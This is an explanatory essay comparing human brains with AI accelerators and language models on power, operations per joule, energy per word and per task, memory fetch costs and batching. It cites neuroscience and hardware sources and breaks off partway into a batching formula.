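# Human brains and machines compared in energy, computation and speed, and what the differences mean for robots and AI

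## The quantities being compared

Human brains and digital computers both take in information, store it and turn it into action, and people have compared them for about as long as electronic computers have existed. The comparison has become more practical since AI systems began to write software, answer questions and steer robots, because an observer can now measure the resources a person and a machine each use to do the same task. Energy usually gets the most attention, but time, memory and the experience needed to learn a skill are also resources, and a machine can be very efficient with one and wasteful with another.

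The best-known comparison is between a brain that runs on 20 watts and a data centre (a building full of computers that serve customers over a network) that draws many megawatts. Riaz gave a typical version in September 2026, writing in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that a brain reads a page on roughly the power of a lightbulb, while AI systems can need vast infrastructure to reproduce a small part of what brains do. Other writers have compared the brain with very different machines. Zimmer (2006), in *You’re a Dim Bulb*, reported a claim by the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that a computer as powerful as a 10-watt brain would need a gigawatt, which is a hundred million times as much power. Scientific American used Fujitsu's K, then the most powerful supercomputer in the world, which drew enough electricity for 10,000 homes. Balasubramanian (2021),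 in *Brain power*, used the 80-watt computer he was typing on, which draws four times as much power as a 20-watt brain.

We can't learn much about brains from a number that ranges from four to a hundred million depending on the machine chosen. One problem is that a data centre serves many people at once. If it draws 100 megawatts and works on a million requests at any moment, each request accounts for 100 watts. The other problem is that a watt is a rate, one joule per second, so the total energy depends on how long the job takes. If the machine finishes each request in ten seconds, it uses 1,000 joules per request. A person who spends five minutes on the same request uses 6,000 joules of brain energy (20 watts for 300 seconds). But if the data centre drew the same 100 megawatts while handling only a hundred thousand requests at a time, it would use 10,000 joules per request, more than the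 person.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, objects even to the milder comparison of one brain with one chip that draws hundreds of watts, because it "neglects the relative throughput of these systems", or how much work each finishes per second. The review corrects for this by comparing joules per word, and by that measure large language models (the networks behind chatbots) are as energy-efficient as people or more so.

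### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith (2020) gives the standard account of how it works in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and considers this account basically settled science. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions unequal inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When signals from other neurons push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon, the long fibre that leads away from the cell body, to the axon's many endings. Calcium enters there and may trigger the release of a chemical messenger. At the junction between the two neurons, called a synapse, the messenger crosses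 a very thin gap and opens channels in the next neuron, raising or lowering that neuron's voltage.

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, a spike that reaches a synapse triggers the release of neurotransmitter only about 20% of the time. When it does, the size of the effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which neuroscientists often summarise as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with use, and much of what a person learns is stored in them. Artificial neural networks use a simplified version of this idea, in which the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, serve as the weights. This version leaves out a good deal, including chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons at once and whatever the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as the neurons, contribute to thought.

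The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The evidence does not support that much precision. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) points out that the figure comes from a 2009 study of only four male brains, so the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference.

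Synapses are harder to count, since only an electron microscope shows them and they start to decay shortly after death. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, and between 10^14 and 10^15 in all (a hundred trillion to a thousand trillion). Most calculations of what the brain does per second start from synapses, so this tenfold uncertainty matters more than the argument about neurons. These calculations also need a firing rate. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second but seldom do, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of one to ten times a second.

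### The source of the 20 watts

Physiologists estimate a living brain's power use from its oxygen consumption, because they can't measure the power directly. They multiply the blood flow by the difference in oxygen content between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it. S. S. Kety developed the original methods, and Schurr (2025), in *Where Is the Oxygen?*, quotes his result of about 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per minute for each 100 grams of brain, or roughly 50 millilitres per minute for the whole organ.

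The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, and burning glucose releases about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen consumed. Fifty millilitres of oxygen a minute therefore give 1,050 joules a minute, or 17.5 watts. Estimates that start from calories are slightly higher. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 watts, and *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives 415, or 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts, which probably reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

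The same arithmetic works for the body. A resting adult consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, of which the brain takes 49, according to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use. The whole body's consumption is equivalent to about 88 watts. An ordinary diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day averages 97 watts, hence the round figure of 100 watts for a human body.

### Transistors, clock rates and FLOP

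A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on or off. Engineers join transistors into gates that carry out simple logic, and gates into circuits that store, add or multiply numbers. A clock signal synchronizes the circuits, and the clock rate is the number of clock cycles per second, typically one to several billion in a modern processor.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers, such as 2.5 times 0.31, and FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine does per second. A general-purpose processor works through a program a few instructions at a time. An accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. This suits neural networks, because running one consists largely of multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the results. In 2020, Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s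 was more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software. He listed Nvidia's V100, an accelerator of that period, at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17.

FLOP/s ratings measure only arithmetic. The arithmetic units stand idle if numbers can't reach them fast enough, and Carlsmith cautions that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck. A FLOP is also not equivalent to a spike at a synapse. Olin-Ammentorp equates the two to make a comparison possible, but calls this step "undoubtedly reductive".

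### Efficiency as a ratio

Efficiency is output divided by the resource used, so the word has a definite meaning only once someone specifies both. The neuroscientist Jamadar (2025) calls the brain "remarkably energy-efficient considering its computational power". Physiologists have measured the brain's energy use, but estimates of its computation differ by many powers of ten, so nobody can yet put a firm number on the claim, though it may well be right.

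Four ratios cover most of the comparisons that people draw between brains and machines.

| Ratio | Output | Cost | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | elementary operations | energy | higher |
| Joules per task | a finished task | energy | lower |
| Data per skill learned | a skill at a stated level | examples or hours of experience | lower |
| Seconds per response | a response | time | lower |

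Operations per joule is the same number as operations per second per watt, because a watt is a joule per second.

Power is easily confused with energy, and latency with throughput. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so a 1,000-watt kettle that boils for two minutes uses less energy than a 20-watt lamp that burns for two hours. Latency is the time from an input to the response, and throughput is the work finished per second. A machine that takes in 1,000 sentences together and returns all the translations after 20 seconds has a throughput of 50 sentences a second and a latency of 20 seconds. An interpreter who translates one sentence every five seconds has a throughput of only 0.2 sentences a second, but a latency of five seconds. Operators of AI systems deliberately accept higher latency in exchange for higher throughput by batching, which means running many requests through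 a model at once. As Olin-Ammentorp describes, larger batches lower the energy per request, up to a point, but lengthen the wait.

Training fits a model to data, and inference runs the fitted model. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and takes about 10^10 to label one picture, so training it took about as much computation as labeling a billion pictures. People, however, learn while they work, so it is hard to say how much of a person's energy went into training.

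### A calculator against a person

Comparisons of energy efficiency depend heavily on the unit of work by which energy is divided. In round figures, a pocket calculator runs on a ten-thousandth of a watt and divides two eight-digit numbers in a tenth of a second, using a hundred-thousandth of a joule. A person with pencil and paper might need a minute for the same division, in which the brain uses 1,200 joules, about a hundred million times as much.

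Now divide the energy by faces recognised. The person knows a friend's face in perhaps half a second, for 10 joules, and the calculator cannot do it for any amount of energy. (A phone that unlocks at the sight of its owner can, so this is a limit of calculators and not of machines.)

The brain does better than the calculator on operations per joule. With 10^14 synapses and, on average, one spike a second at each, it passes some 6 × 10^15 spikes through synapses during that minute of long division, or 5 × 10^12 per joule. If the calculator needs a few thousand logic steps for the same sum, it performs a few hundred million per joule. The brain therefore performs about ten thousand times as many operations per joule, even though it uses a hundred million times as much energy for the task. The calculator's figures are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change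 any of these rankings. The brain can rank so differently on the two measures because nearly all of its spikes had nothing to do with long division and instead kept the person breathing, upright in a chair and aware of the room.

### Where to draw the boundary

It is therefore debatable whether to count the whole brain's energy use towards a single calculation. Quanta Magazine reports that a review of brain-imaging studies by Jamadar and her colleagues found that effortful tasks use only about 5% more energy than rest. At least half of the brain's energy goes to maintaining the voltage across its membranes, which keeps neurons ready to fire whether or not they do. For a 20-watt brain, 5% is one watt, so the long division used about 60 joules more than rest would have.

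Olin-Ammentorp argues for counting the brain's full 20 watts, because a person could not produce words for long without background processes such as regulating the body and processing sights and sounds. For learning, the same review uses the whole body's 100 watts, since the body may help to gather the signals from which a person learns. A minute of thought thus uses 60, 1,200 or 6,000 joules, depending on whether one counts 1 watt, the brain's 20 watts or the body's 100.

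Machines have the same problem. Suppose an accelerator draws 1,000 watts when busy, and its share of the cooling, power supplies and other processors in the building adds 500. If it is busy only half the time, and it and its surroundings still draw 500 watts when idle, then each hour of work uses 1,500 watt-hours plus another 500 for the matching idle hour, so the effective figure is 2,000 watts. These numbers are illustrative, but a factor of two between the chip and the working installation is quite possible, so comparing the chip's rating with the power used by a whole human body favors the machine.

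Idle time also adds to the energy people use per hour of work. A brain draws 20 watts day and night, which comes to 480 watt-hours over 24 hours. Spread over an eight-hour working day, that is 60 watt-hours per hour of work, or 300 for the whole body.

The right boundary depends on the decision. An engineer sizing a robot's battery has to count everything the robot carries. Someone estimating how much energy a society would save by giving a task to a machine should count very little for the person, perhaps the one extra watt, because the person will keep living and eating whether or not they do the task.

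## Energy per operation and per finished task

Comparing brains and chips fairly by operations per joule requires knowing how the brain uses its 20 watts, because only a small part powers anything like arithmetic.

### The brain's energy budget

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) splits the cortex's energy use into computation and communication. A preprint of the same work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts.

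The split between computation and communication follows from the paper's definition of computation. Under this definition, each neuron makes a small estimate about the world from its inputs, such as whether a horizontal bar is in view, and signals the result through the time between one spike and the next. Balasubramanian explains in a commentary on the paper that the energy used for computation is then the energy a neuron needs to restore its ion balance after incoming signals disturb it. The energy used for communication keeps axons charged, sends spikes along them and recycles the packets that hold chemical messengers. Communication carries information from place to place without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain.

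The two figures add up to 3.6 watts, far short of the brain's 20, partly because they cover only the cortex. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates that the cortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy. The figures also count only energy from ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and cells lose a good part of the energy in glucose as heat when they make ATP. Balasubramanian adds that Levy and Calvert assign another 27% of cortical power to building synapses, which he takes to be the energy needed for continual learning.

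Dividing the brain's operations by 0.1 watts would overstate its efficiency relative to a chip, because the 0.1 watts covers only computation, while a chip's rated power includes its wiring. The figure is also somewhat uncertain. A year earlier, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, had put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio of communication to computation at more than 20.

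Lennie asked how many spikes the cortex has enough energy to fire. He took an existing energy budget for rat neurons and scaled it up for human ones, which have longer fibres and, by his count, about 17,500 synapses each. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. Slightly more than half goes to the currents that the spike sets off in receiving neurons, and a third goes to sending it along the axon. By his estimate, the human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules a minute, and half of that runs the pumps that move ions across membranes. Most of the pumps' share keeps neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute for spikes. That is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 times a second, or about once every six seconds. If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes a second,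 only about one neuron in 300 can send one at any moment.

These figures also suggest a much smaller gap between communication and computation. The currents in receiving neurons, which Levy and Calvert count as computation, use about 7% of the cortex's energy in Lennie's account. Sending spikes and releasing messengers uses about another 7%, and maintaining the resting voltage of neurons uses 28%. Even if all 28% counted as communication, the ratio would be about five to one. Both accounts are calculated from assumed cell properties, and no experiment has measured the energy used for communication and computation separately, so the ratio of 35 is best read as the result of one way of classifying energy use.

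Later budgets attribute more of the energy to signalling. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts signalling at 70% of the energy used by grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses. Transmission at synapses takes 49%, and spikes take only 9%. White matter, which consists mainly of long-distance fibres, uses 18% of its energy for signalling and most of the rest to maintain resting voltages. The share for spikes is smaller partly because the sodium that enters a neuron during a spike is only about 25% more than the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review of brain imaging. Older budgets therefore overestimated the energy used by each spike, and they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle messenger packets.

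If each spike uses less energy than Lennie assumed, the cortex can sustain a higher firing rate. When he changed his main assumptions together to lower the energy per spike, the sustainable rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second. That is still low, which matters because every estimate of the brain's operations per joule uses a firing rate as a multiplier.

### The brain's operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. With an average of 0.7 spikes a second and 10^14 synapses, the brain performs 7 × 10^13 operations a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 trillion operations per joule, or 35 trillion if the brain has 10^15 synapses. Each operation therefore uses between about 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule).

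A separate estimate for the cortex gives a similar answer. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the cortex's energy use by its density of synapses, and finds a rate of 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules a second per synapse in primates. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules, so this is roughly 2 to 4 × 10^-14 watts per synapse. If each synapse performs 0.7 operations a second, the cortex performs 17 to 30 trillion operations per joule. This estimate doesn't require the number of synapses in the whole brain, but it relies on the same firing rate.

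The firing rate is the less certain input. Lennie's 0.16 spikes a second would lower the range to between 0.8 and 8 trillion operations per joule. Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 spikes a second, which would raise it to between 20 and 200 trillion. The higher rate is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy supply, since Lennie calculated that 1.8 spikes a second throughout the cortex would use more energy than the entire brain normally does. He also pointed out that electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones, so recordings probably overstate the average. About one spike a second seems the safest assumption for a human cortex.

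The estimate also depends on whether every arriving spike counts as an operation. Only about a fifth of them cause a synapse to release its messenger, and counting just those would reduce Olin-Ammentorp's range to between 0.7 and 7 trillion. But a chip's multiplications by zero also count as operations, so counting every arriving spike is arguably the closer match.

### Operations per joule in current accelerators

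Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, advertises rates that need several corrections before they can be compared with these figures. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) describes a server with eight Blackwell accelerators that draws at most about 14.3 kilowatts. Its headline rate is 144 petaFLOPS, or 1.44 × 10^17 operations a second, which works out at 10 trillion operations per joule.

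That headline figure assumes sparsity, meaning that the model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip part of the work. Many models lack this pattern, and without it the rate halves to 72 petaFLOPS. The figure also assumes 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are more precise but take more energy to multiply, the rate halves again to 36 petaFLOPS, or 2.5 trillion operations per joule. Either precision is a reasonable match for a synapse, whose strength holds about 4.7 bits of information according to an estimate that Olin-Ammentorp uses.

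Different ways of counting operations account for a further factor of two. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while the estimate for the brain counts a spike's effect at a synapse as one. If each multiplication and its addition are counted together as one operation, the server performs about 1.3 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, performs more operations per joule. Nvidia publishes figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin accelerators, and that power total includes cooling and everything else in the building. The table applies the corrections to both systems and gives the results in trillions of operations per joule.

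| System | 4-bit, with sparsity | 4-bit, no sparsity | 8-bit, no sparsity | 8-bit, multiply-add counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 server, 14.3 kW | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Vera Rubin site, 100 MW | 20 | 14 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

At 8 bits, the Rubin site just reaches the bottom of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain. At 4 bits without sparsity, it reaches 7 trillion multiply-adds, well within the range. Olin-Ammentorp compared the range with data on 170 accelerators from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey and found that most fell below it. He thought that progress could close the gap within about a decade. Rubin's peak figures already partly close it, although NVIDIA labels the specifications preliminary.

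Where power is measured can affect an efficiency figure as much as a new generation of chip does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B200's rating as 1,200 watts, but the server draws almost 1,800 watts for each B200 it contains. Using the chip's rating alone would therefore make the B200 look about 50% more efficient than it is inside a server. Its successor, the B300, is rated at 1,400 watts and does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic, which makes it only about 30% more efficient than the B200 when both are compared by chip rating.

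These are all peak rates, and real workloads run below them because the arithmetic units often sit idle until data arrives. The brain's figure is already an average over ordinary activity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes that current hardware sustains about one trillion FLOP per joule once data movement, cooling and idle units are included. That figure is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. It equals half a trillion multiply-adds per joule, which puts the brain ahead by a factor of 7 to 70.

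Sharma's own estimate of the brain's lead is larger, at roughly 30 to 3,000 times (1.5 to 3.5 powers of ten). Almost all of the difference comes from his higher figure for the brain's operations per second. Olin-Ammentorp uses 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14, while Sharma uses 10^15 to 10^17, because the upper part of his range also counts processing in the branches of neurons and slower chemical effects. If those processes matter to thought, counting only spikes at synapses understates the brain's computation, but nobody has shown how many FLOP it would take to replace them. Sharma's peak figures for the B200 at low precision are about double what Nvidia's datasheet supports, but the comparison uses the sustained figure.

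So the brain probably still performs more elementary operations per joule than working AI hardware, by somewhere between a few times and a few thousand times. As with the pocket calculator, though, this doesn't show which of them uses less energy for a given job.

### Joules per word

Energy per word is one way to compare brains with language models, since both produce words. People converse at a median of about 200 words a minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word at that rate. Conversation usually ranges from 100 to 300 words a minute, which gives 12 to 4 joules per word.

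For the machines, Olin-Ammentorp used a public benchmark that measured the energy use of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 accelerators. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At Sharma's trillion FLOP per joule, that is 0.2 joules per token or 0.4 joules per word, a fifteenth of the 6 joules for speech. A model would have to use 1.5 trillion parameters for every token to match speech. These figures apply only when the accelerator batches requests from many users. A model that answers one person at a time uses far more energy per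 word.

Benchmarks of this kind can also leave out part of the installation's energy use. If they measure only the accelerators, the B200's figures suggest that the rest of the server adds about 50%. Cooling and power conversion add another 20% to 50%, according to Sharma. Together these would roughly double the energy per word, which matters for a model that already needs 3 joules but hardly matters for one that needs 0.4.

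The human figure is easier to dispute, because it counts all 20 of the brain's watts toward speech. A speaker needs the brain's background work, but some of that energy goes to things the language model can't do, such as watching a listener's face or keeping a body upright. At the other extreme, counting only the one extra watt that mental effort requires gives 0.3 joules per word. The 100-billion-parameter model would then use slightly more energy than the speaker, reversing the result even though the measurements are the same.

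Words also differ in how much thought they need. A radiologist studies an image before writing "no fracture," which makes those two words much more valuable than small talk at 200 words a minute. A model can use about the same energy per word for small talk and radiology reports, but if one report in ten is wrong and someone has to find it, the comparison should also include the energy used for checking.

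Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more energy for each word the user reads. The steps are usually hidden from the user, but each hidden word takes about as much energy as a visible one. At 0.4 joules per word, writing 14 hidden words for each visible one raises the total to 6 joules per visible word, which matches the figure for speech. A hard question may need many more hidden words. If a model writes 5,000 of them to produce a 50-word answer, it uses about 2,000 joules, or 40 per visible word, nearly seven times the figure for speech.

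But speech alone is then the wrong comparison, because a person would also stop to think. If they think for five minutes and speak for 15 seconds, the brain uses 6,300 joules, about three times as much as the model. Energy per answer is a fairer measure than energy per visible word because it includes both the model's hidden words and the person's silent thinking, as long as the answers are equally good.

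### A page of text and an illustration

The best-known comparison of finished tasks measured carbon emissions instead of energy. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared people with two text systems, ChatGPT and BLOOM, and two image systems, DALL-E2 and Midjourney. The systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but the study's design clearly shows how much the result depends on which emissions are counted.

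They assumed that a human writes 300 words an hour, Mark Twain's pace according to a writers' magazine, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. To estimate the writer's emissions, they took 50 minutes' worth of the average annual emissions of a resident of the writer's country, from all activities including heating and transport. A page came to 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide for an American and 180 grams for an Indian. They estimated 2.2 grams per query for ChatGPT and 1.6 grams for BLOOM. Training accounted for 1.84 grams of the ChatGPT figure, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and served 10 million queries a day.

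Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that the AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page than human writers. The printed inputs don't quite give that result, since dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640 for ChatGPT against an American writer, where the paper has 1,100. The image results do follow from their inputs. The average illustration job costs $200 and illustrators charge $62.50 an hour, so they estimated that an illustration takes 3.2 hours, which emits 5,500 grams for an American artist. DALL-E2, at 2.2 grams, emits 2,500 times less. For Midjourney, they relied on its chief executive's remark that an image might take 5, 10 or 50 thousand trillion operations. They used the highest number, which comes to about 4.5 watt-hours on an accelerator of the time.

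These inputs could contain large errors without changing the conclusion, provided one accepts the boundary, which is harder to do. An American whose page is written by a machine still heats the house and drives to the shops, so the 1,400 grams are still emitted. They would count as a saving only if using the machine meant that fewer people existed. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the freed time in ways that also harm the environment, and that they may request more writing because it is cheap.

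Converting their emissions figures to energy lets us compare the results with and without training. Training GPT-3, the model behind ChatGPT, took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 0.43 grams per watt-hour. At that rate, running the model for one query took about 3,200 joules, or about 18,600 with its share of training included. The table divides the writer's energy for a 50-minute page by each of these two figures.

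| What counts for the writer | Joules per page | Multiple of running ChatGPT | Multiple including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra power for mental effort, 1 W | 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Whole brain, 20 W | 60,000 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Whole body, 100 W | 300,000 | 94 | 16 |
| Body and a 75 W laptop | 525,000 | 160 | 28 |
| Average American emissions, converted at the same rate | 12,000,000 | 3,700 | 630 |

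Depending on what is counted, the person uses a sixth of the machine's energy for the same page of text or several thousand times as much. The first row suits a writer who would be at the desk anyway. It leaves out the energy used in the writer's education, so including the machine's training there somewhat biases the comparison against the machine. The row with the laptop is the most useful for an office that wants to know how its electricity bill will change, although the office pays for the laptop and not for the writer's food. The laptop alone uses 225,000 joules while the writer works, which is 12 times the machine's total including training.

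The result is similar for illustration. The artist's brain uses 64 watt-hours in 3.2 hours, while generating a Midjourney image uses 4.5 watt-hours. But the mental effort adds only one watt to the brain's power use, or 3.2 watt-hours in total, which is less than the image uses.

In some rows, switching to a newer model changes the machine's figure more than changing the boundary does. At 0.4 joules per word, a 100-billion-parameter model uses 100 joules to write a page. That is a thirtieth of the human figure even at one watt, and the model could write about 7,000 hidden words before it used more energy than the person. People write slowly, which is why the machine uses less energy here, although it used slightly more for speech under the same boundary.

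Tomlinson and colleagues left revision out of both sides, reasoning that human and machine drafts both need it. Revision could matter a lot, because by their own estimate, someone who takes a minute to type a request and waits four seconds for the reply accounts for 30 grams of emissions, about 15 times as much as the AI system. If the person then spends ten minutes correcting the page, their brain alone uses 12,000 joules, many times what the newer model used to write it.

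### Prompts and long tasks

Prompts vary too much for the popular "energy per prompt" figure to be of much use. At the same estimate of 0.4 joules per word, a direct answer of 300 words takes 120 joules, or 0.03 watt-hours. If the model first writes 5,000 hidden words, the total is about 2,100 joules, or 0.6 watt-hours. The user may notice only a longer wait. An average over all prompts mostly reflects how many of them are short.

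The spread is wider still for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions. An agent fixing a bug in a program may open files, run tests, read the errors and try again. Each token it reads needs roughly as much arithmetic as a token it writes.

Consider an agent that takes 100 steps and handles 5,000 new tokens at each. If the system stores its intermediate results and processes each token only once, the agent handles 500,000 tokens in all. At 0.2 joules per token, that takes 100,000 joules, or 28 watt-hours. If the system instead had to process the whole history again at every step, the total would be about 25 million tokens and 5 million joules. The agent would do the same work and reach the same result for 50 times the energy. (Both figures leave out the extra work of relating each new token to a long history, which can be considerable.)

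Suppose the task would take a person four hours. In that time the brain uses 288,000 joules, the whole body 1.4 million, and the body with a laptop 2.5 million. The agent that stores its results uses less energy than any of these, while the one that starts afresh at each step uses more than all of them. Even the efficient agent uses about seven times the 14,400 joules that the person's extra mental effort would take. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that software design can determine whether the agent or the person uses less energy, even when the model and chip are the same.

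If an agent completes a task on half its attempts, the 100,000 joules per attempt become, on average, 200,000 per finished task. Someone also has to be able to tell which attempts worked. If checking the result takes a person half an hour at a laptop, the person's body and the laptop together use 315,000 joules, more than the agent used on both attempts.

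## Memory, data movement and brain-like chips

A language model uses little energy per word only while many people share the hardware, because an accelerator uses far more energy to fetch a parameter from memory than to multiply by it. The parameters sit in memory chips beside the processor. To produce one token, the processor loads each parameter in use, multiplies an input by it and then drops it to make room for the next. The brain doesn't have to load parameters this way, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it to arriving spikes. As Riaz explains, engineers call the constant traffic between processor and memory the Von Neumann bottleneck, a name that dates to the computer scientist John Backus in 1978.

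### The energy cost of a fetch

Accelerators keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. For Nvidia's H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses values of 0.52 picojoules per FLOP and 11.68 picojoules per bit moved from HBM. At those values, fetching a 16-bit parameter takes 187 picojoules. Multiplying an input by the parameter and adding the result to a running total takes two FLOP, or about 1 picojoule, so the fetch uses about 180 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

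The processor also has small memories of its own, which hold much less but take less energy to read. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the energy per byte at each level of memory in the A100, the H100's predecessor. The table converts these figures to energy per 16-bit number.

| Step on an A100 | Picojoules | Multiple of the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 1.4 | 1 |
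| Read from memory inside one core | 25 | 18 |
| Read from the cache that all cores share | 75 | 54 |
| Send over the link to another accelerator | 128 | 91 |
| Read from HBM | 210 | 150 |

The A100 and H100 figures are not independent, because both come from the same microbenchmarks (small programs that exercise one part of a chip at a time) by Antepara and colleagues. But Karfakis and colleagues tested their figures by predicting the energy of 127 language-model runs on a single A100, without adjusting any figure to fit. The average error was 3.4% for inference and 4.4% for training. They also checked the predicted numbers of bytes and operations against the chip's counters, which makes it less likely that two large errors cancelled out.

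Other sources give very different numbers for memory. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip that runs reasoning models, cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM. Most of the gap between this and the A100's 13.1 picojoules per bit comes from how much of the chip is counted. Karfakis and colleagues assign only 4.6 of the 13.1 to the memory and the other 8.5 to overhead on the processor. On a chip laid out like the A100, even a memory that used no energy would therefore cut the energy of a fetch by only about a third. Older figures are too high for current chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an estimate of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules per 64 bits, or 20 to 40 per bit, which describes chips from around 2008.

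The brain saves energy by leaving its synaptic strengths where they are. If it had to fetch 4.7 bits each time a spike reached a synapse, at the H100's energy per bit, it would need 3,800 watts for 10^14 synapses receiving 0.7 spikes a second each, and 38,000 watts for 10^15. The brain does use energy for transport, and Levy and Calvert think it uses more for this than for computing. But it transports spikes, and a single spike serves all of the thousands of synapses that its axon reaches.

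### Storage in synapses and in accelerators

Keeping every parameter in place requires a lot of storage. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain holds between 59 and 590 terabytes, based on 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits each.

No single accelerator comes close to the brain's estimated memory capacity. AMD lists 432 gigabytes of HBM for its MI455X, and Herald Business' *AMD launches next-gen AI rack Helios with Samsung HBM4, challenging Nvidia* (2026) puts Nvidia's Rubin at 288 gigabytes. The brain's estimated capacity is 140 to 1,400 times that of the MI455X. AMD's Helios rack, which joins 72 of these chips, holds 31 terabytes, so two racks would match the lower estimate and 19 would match the higher. Customers don't always want more memory, though. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that AMD has added a version, the MI450X, with less memory and the same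 rack throughput.

Ordinary disks can hold 59 terabytes at modest cost, but they are far too slow to keep a processor supplied with data. Even the MI455X, which reads 23.3 terabytes a second, would need two and a half seconds to read all 59 terabytes once, whereas a brain has all of its synapses available at every moment.

The figure of 4.7 bits is much less certain than it looks. It comes from a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues, who estimated that they could tell apart about 26 sizes of synapse in rat brain tissue. Picking one of 26 options takes 4.7 bits. Olin-Ammentorp points out that this covers only the shape of the spine, the small bump on the receiving neuron, and leaves out other properties such as how likely the synapse is to release its messenger. Counting those would raise the figure. But the useful storage is smaller if neighbouring synapses largely duplicate each other, or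 if the brain can't use such fine differences in size. A range of 1 to 10 bits seems reasonable, though it is a judgement and nobody has measured it. Combined with the uncertainty about the number of synapses, it gives 12.5 to 1,250 terabytes.

Even that range leaves out the information about which two neurons each synapse joins. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 36 bits. Storing an arbitrary network of this size on a computer would take about 41 bits per synapse, or 510 terabytes at the lower synapse count. Real brains need less, because most neurons connect mainly to others nearby. Artificial networks mostly avoid storing these addresses by connecting every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, but this adds many connections that do little.

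These are all estimates of capacity. We don't know how much of that capacity a person's knowledge fills, so the estimates don't show that a machine would need 59 terabytes to know what a person knows.

### Batching

Since an accelerator can't keep its parameters in place, it has to spread the cost of each fetch over as much work as possible. If 100 people are waiting for their next token from the same model, the processor can load a parameter once and use it for all 100. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token for a batch of b requests as

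E(b) ≈ (m·b + k) / b = m + k/b

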